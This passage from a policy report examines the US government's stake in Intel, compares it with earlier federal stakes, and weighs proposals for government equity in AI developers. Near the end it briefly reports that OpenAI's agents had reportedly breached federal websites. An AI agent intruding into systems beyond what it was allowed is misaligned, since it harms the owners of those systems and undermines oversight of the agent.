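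The second quarter was better. Even if Altera spent the same amount again, other customers must have brought in about $150 million. But this was less than 3% of the foundry's revenue, nearly all of which comes from making Intel's own chips. The foundry still lost $2.1 billion in the quarter, down from $3.2 billion a year earlier.

Intel may receive more orders. According to SiliconANGLE's *Intel to launch $15B stock sale amid AI boom, advanced packaging demand* (2026), Zinsner said in March 2026 that Intel was close to signing deals worth billions of dollars a year for advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. Intel is also developing a security processor with Fortinet, a network security company. In November Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft on its Azure cloud service, covering packaging and Intel's Xeon server processors. In its first-quarter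 filing, Intel still warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next manufacturing process, if it could not find enough committed demand. The risks listed in its July results no longer include a pause, but they do include the effort to win large outside customers. It is not known whether the administration helped with any of this.

Demand for AI computing explains much more of the recovery. AI data centers need general-purpose processors, which Intel sells, as well as specialized AI chips. Revenue from Intel's data center and AI division grew 59% in the second quarter of 2026 and 78% in the third, to $7.3 billion. Revenue from its PC chip division fell 5% in the third quarter. Tan said in July that AI was driving "unprecedented demand for compute". Intel was selling more of its own products, which it had been designing and making long before the government owned any shares.

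The share price fits this explanation. It barely moved in the two weeks after the signing. Even counting the earlier jump on the first reports of a stake, the deal accounts for only a few dollars of a rise that took the price above $140. Most of the rise came in 2026, when other chip companies were also gaining. According to a report carried by Euronext in August, Intel had nearly tripled since the start of the year, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the industry, had risen nearly 75%. Two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached record highs in June. By early November, Intel and Arm had each fallen 60% and Marvell had fallen 55%.

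Intel's stock rose much more than the index, so factors specific to the company also contributed. These may include government backing, higher factory yields (the share of chips that are usable), and Tan's cost-cutting, which helped reduce the workforce from 101,400 to 82,300 in a year, although about 3,000 of those jobs went with Altera. The stake probably made Intel's survival more certain in the autumn of 2025, when it was still in doubt, but there is little sign that the stake caused the boom of 2026.

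### Whether the gain vindicates the deal

Trump publicly celebrated the Intel stake in June 2026. Two months later, when the stake was still worth several times its cost, Lincicome (2026) argued in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that events had strengthened the case against it. The administration had gone on to take shares in many other companies, and he wrote that the single stake had "ballooned into an expansive, risky portfolio". In his view, Intel's share price is the wrong measure, because a profit on one company does not show that officials can pick winners, and an early success may encourage them to make worse bets. Intel's shares have since fallen from $95 in the August offering to $57.40, which supports his point about risk.

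The best reply is that Lincicome judges the stake as if the government had bought the shares with new money, when it had already awarded Intel the grants. The realistic alternative was to pay the grants and own nothing. Compared with that, taxpayers would have lost little except the profit-sharing and the construction milestones, even if the shares had later become worthless. The share price could fall by half from its November level and the government would still be ahead.

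This works well for Intel, but it covers only stakes that replace grants the government was going to pay anyway. It also leaves out the damage to the government's reputation as a contracting partner, which the share price doesn't reflect. Companies have now seen the government hold back money under a signed contract until the recipient gave up part of its ownership. The next company offered a federal grant has reason to trust the promise less, and may ask for more money or build less in return. Nobody has measured this effect, and a gain of $16 billion may well be larger. But another bad month for chip stocks could erase that gain, and the damage to the government's reputation would probably last longer.

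## Use of the deal as a model for chip and AI companies

Since August 2025, the Commerce Department has asked several smaller chip companies for shares in return for federal money. Trump has also talked about taking stakes in the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but by early December 2026 none was known to have agreed. The Intel deal is an awkward model for these AI companies because they do not need money that the government is withholding, as Intel did.

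### How the Intel stake compares with others

The best-known American precedents are the rescues of the financial crisis. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors, which left bankruptcy in 2009 with the government owning 61% of it. Unlike the Intel stake, both stakes gave the government control, and it pushed out both companies' chief executives and chose much of GM's new board. The government also planned to sell both stakes, whereas the Intel agreement sets no date for a sale. It had sold its last AIG shares by the end of 2012 and its last GM shares by the end of 2013.

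The government's stake in AIG also led to a lawsuit much like the one over Intel. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued the government, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares. He awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out his ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. This is one reason it matters that Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf.

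The government holds no ordinary shares in U.S. Steel, but it has a golden share, which it received when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. The golden share lets it veto named decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a study by the investment bank Jefferies, describes this as the most governance-intensive instrument the government holds. In September 2025 U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois plant after Lutnick said the president would block it. The government has no such veto over Intel's unfinished factory in Ohio.

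The Pentagon's July 2025 deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, provided assured demand as well as capital. The Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which it can convert into common stock and which rank ahead of common stock if the company fails. It also guaranteed MP a minimum price for its main product for ten years and promised buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. Intel's foundry needed customers at least as badly as it needed cash, but Intel's stock agreement did not commit the government to buy any additional chips.

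### Later stakes in chip companies

The first chip start-up to follow Intel was xLight, which is developing a new light source for the machines that print the smallest circuits. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. On 1 December 2025 NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the CHIPS Act's research program, announced a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million. Commerce would receive $150 million of equity in return. xLight did not expect to start using its prototype until 2028.

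On 29 July 2026 Commerce announced seven more letters, worth up to $874 million in total. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists the recipients:

| Company | Maximum award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links built in beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | Memory for AI systems |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Advanced packaging |
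| Extropic | $75 million | Chips that compute with random heat fluctuations |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating materials for chips and packaging |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious parts |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for optical components |

Commerce is to receive a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each company as a condition of the funding. The announcement did not give the size or price of the stakes, and Commerce still had to carry out further checks and approve the final awards.

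These deals copy Intel's exchange of shares for CHIPS Act money, but Commerce asked for the shares before it had promised any funding. A company that disliked the terms could decline without losing money it had already been promised. This timing probably also strengthens Commerce's legal position, since the CHIPS Act ties required payments to the application.

The same change makes the money less of a subsidy. xLight would sell $150 million of equity for $150 million, the same terms a venture capital fund would offer at that valuation. Such a deal may help a start-up that private investors consider too risky, but it does less to close the cost gap between American and foreign factories.

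Equity now affects grants for factories as well as for research. Commerce made awards for nine new manufacturing projects in the year after July 2025, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). It considered whether the company would provide equity when it set the amounts. A company with a weaker project could therefore win more money by offering shares, though GAO does not report that this has happened.

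*Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, is the fullest public count of the government's stakes. In July 2026, before the seven new letters, it listed 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion, a third of it in Intel. The Commerce Department had 17 deals, the Defense Department seven, and the Energy Department two, while the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests mainly abroad, had six. These add up to 32 rather than 30, presumably because some deals involve two agencies.

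The count measures announced deals, so it overstates what the government owns. Nine of Commerce's 17 deals are with quantum computing companies. Commerce announced those nine in a single week, and Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) describes them as closer to term sheets than to signed agreements. The government keeps no combined register of its holdings, according to Roytburg (2026).

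One of the newer deals is with an AI company. In June 2026 Commerce awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, an Nvidia-backed company that builds AI models for science, to develop new materials for chipmaking. Reuters' *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors* (2026) includes it among the companies in the government's push to turn grants into equity. But SandboxAQ received the money for a chip project, and developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have no comparable grants to exchange for equity.

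### What the AI companies and politicians proposed

The government asked Intel for shares, but the proposal for a government stake in OpenAI came from the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, offered the Trump administration equity in 2025, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*. He had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

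OpenAI published a version of the idea in April 2026. Its policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI presented the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory", and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that it left the funding for policymakers and AI companies to work out.

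On 5 June, Trump said publicly that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He cited Intel as evidence of his skill and joked that he "should be a stockbroker" (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). He also argued that Americans would like AI better if they profited from it.

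A person familiar with Anthropic's government contacts told the Washington Examiner that the company had not entered "any conversations around equity" (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published that month, suggested widening who can hold investment accounts like Trump Accounts, and what the accounts can contain, if unemployment, then 4.3%, reached 5%. It listed sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only among the options for an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

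Inside the administration, Bessent wanted to put any AI shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that they had not reached a decision and that Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalization and called a rival plan from Bernie Sanders a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

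Sanders introduced that plan as a bill on 18 June. It would give the public half of each large AI company through a one-time tax paid in stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The bill has not become law.

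A more specific proposal emerged in early July, under which OpenAI would give the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a source who called the talks "very preliminary". OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. Giving up 5% would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage if its rivals did the same, but if it acted alone, it would have government support that they lacked.

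The proposal does not seem to have advanced much since. On 28 September Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the leading AI developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He again overstated the gain on Intel, putting it at about $60 billion. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. Trump also mentioned the government's cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales, which gives it revenue but no ownership of Nvidia.

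### Whether the Intel model fits AI companies

The government has no grants to withhold from OpenAI or Anthropic, which raise their money from private investors. In June, both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that could reach about $1 trillion each.

The government does have regulatory power over AI companies. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and in July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its own. Mueller suggests that the controls could lead to equity stakes if Trump chose pressure over persuasion. There is no evidence that officials have offered to relax a restriction in exchange for shares. Such a threat would be more serious than the one Intel faced, because being unable to release its main product would hurt a company more than a delayed grant. It would also be harder to defend. A government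 can argue that it should get something in return for a grant, but export controls exist to protect national security, and letting an AI company escape them by handing over stock would not serve that purpose.

A voluntary gift avoids coercion but still needs a legal basis. Axios reported that a deal with the AI developers would probably require an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act would not cover it.

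Agreeing on a share price is a problem mainly if the government buys its stake. Intel's shares traded on an exchange, so anyone could see that the government was buying below the market price. A private company has no market price, only a valuation from its latest funding round, in which a few investors buy a small part of it, often with better rights than ordinary shareholders have. The sums are also much larger, since the $8.87 billion that went into Intel would buy less than 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. A gift of 5% or a tax that takes half the shares needs no agreed price. Sanders's bill faces a different difficulty at companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose AI operations have no share price of their own. The forced split would address this.

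Getting the returns to the public is harder than the proposals suggest. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each person in the United States, but the government would not receive that amount in cash. AI companies tend to spend what they earn. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time" and asked what an equity share would then mean. The government could sell shares to raise cash, but it would then gain less from any later growth. It could instead pass the shares to families through Trump Accounts, but these serve only children, and the law currently limits them to funds that track broad indexes of American stocks.

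Sanders's figures have the same problem on a larger scale. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises everyone more than $1,000 a year from a 5% annual dividend. The dividend would cost about $350 billion a year, and the fund would have to raise most of that by selling shares unless the companies began paying shareholders enormous sums. His office also says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the fund would bear half of them, although it would have paid nothing for its shares.

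A passive stake like the one in Intel would do little to help the government make AI safer. If the government held 5% of OpenAI on those terms, it could not delay a dangerous model, order a test or see test results. It also could not make the company offer cheaper access to researchers or small businesses, and as an investor it would gain from high prices. A golden share could give the government more power, such as a veto over the release of a model that had failed an agreed test, without it owning any ordinary stock. But a law could impose the same rule on every developer, including those that never gave the government a share.

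Sanders wants ownership to bring control, through a commission that would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. With half the shares, the commission could probably stop most proposals that go to a shareholder vote. But shareholders don't usually vote on whether to release a model, so its influence over such decisions would depend on choosing directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

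### The government as regulator, customer and owner

If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of an OpenAI model. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost a 5% owner $5 billion on paper. The government would also have a financial reason to buy from OpenAI, since a large federal contract would raise the value of its shares. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake would amount to a government "stamp of approval" for one company and would hurt competition. If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would not favor one over another, but they would all still have an advantage over newcomers.

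One obvious reply to the concern that stakes would discourage regulation is that the government already profits when companies do well, because it taxes them. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury has a larger claim on OpenAI's future taxable profits than a 5% shareholder would, and few people think this stops the government from regulating. Five billion dollars is also small relative to a federal budget of several trillion. Some critics of the stakes would therefore tax the companies more instead. One advantage of equity over a profits tax is that the government gains when shares rise sharply, even though the company can reinvest its earnings and owe little tax for years.

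But the reply covers only the government's financial interest, and the temptation is more political than financial. Nobody follows OpenAI's tax bill from day to day, whereas a share price is constantly public, and Trump has repeatedly presented Intel's as a personal success. A president who had done the same with OpenAI's would find it embarrassing to announce a restriction that sent the shares down. He might also want to penalize the company. In the TIME interview, Trump threatened AI companies with penalties if their agents broke into government systems, after reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites.

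Some officials who seek equity in companies already help regulate AI. Lutnick negotiated the Intel stake and several others, and in June Trump put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic. Bessent, who wanted AI shares for Trump Accounts, had a large part in shaping the review process for new models. A company could wonder whether offering equity would help its case, even if neither man acts improperly.

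The AIG rescue offers a partial remedy. The government put its AIG shares in a trust run by three independent trustees, which partly separated the voting of those shares from the officials supervising the company. A similar trust for AI shares could separate the people who vote and sell them from the people who decide on releases, but it would not solve the problem of a president who wants the share price to rise.

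### Rules from Congress

Most of these stakes rest on laws that were not written for government shareholding. Of the four agencies that have taken most of them, only the DFC has clear authority from Congress to hold equity, according to Roytburg, and that authority comes from a 2018 law on development projects abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* defends some of the experiments, particularly in critical minerals, where Chinese market power makes ordinary finance difficult. But it criticizes the government for building the portfolio before it has a coherent framework for authorizing, valuing and managing it.

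Taylor-Kale, the former Pentagon official who welcomed Paisner's suit, takes a similar position. She accepts that the government may have good reasons to own shares in strategic companies but wants Congress to set the rules. A statute would not answer Lincicome's objection that officials are bad at choosing companies. It could, however, require an agency to ask for shares before it signs a grant, as Commerce did with xLight, and forbid it to reopen the contract afterwards. It could also require a public register and specify who votes the shares and when the government must sell.

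Congress has shown little interest in extending the idea to AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called the administration's proposal a "head-scratcher", and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said he had little trust in the heads of the AI companies. Sanders's bill, by contrast, asks for ten times the share that OpenAI was prepared to give. Without a new law, the administration would have to rely on companies to volunteer and on existing statutes that the Intel case may soon narrow.
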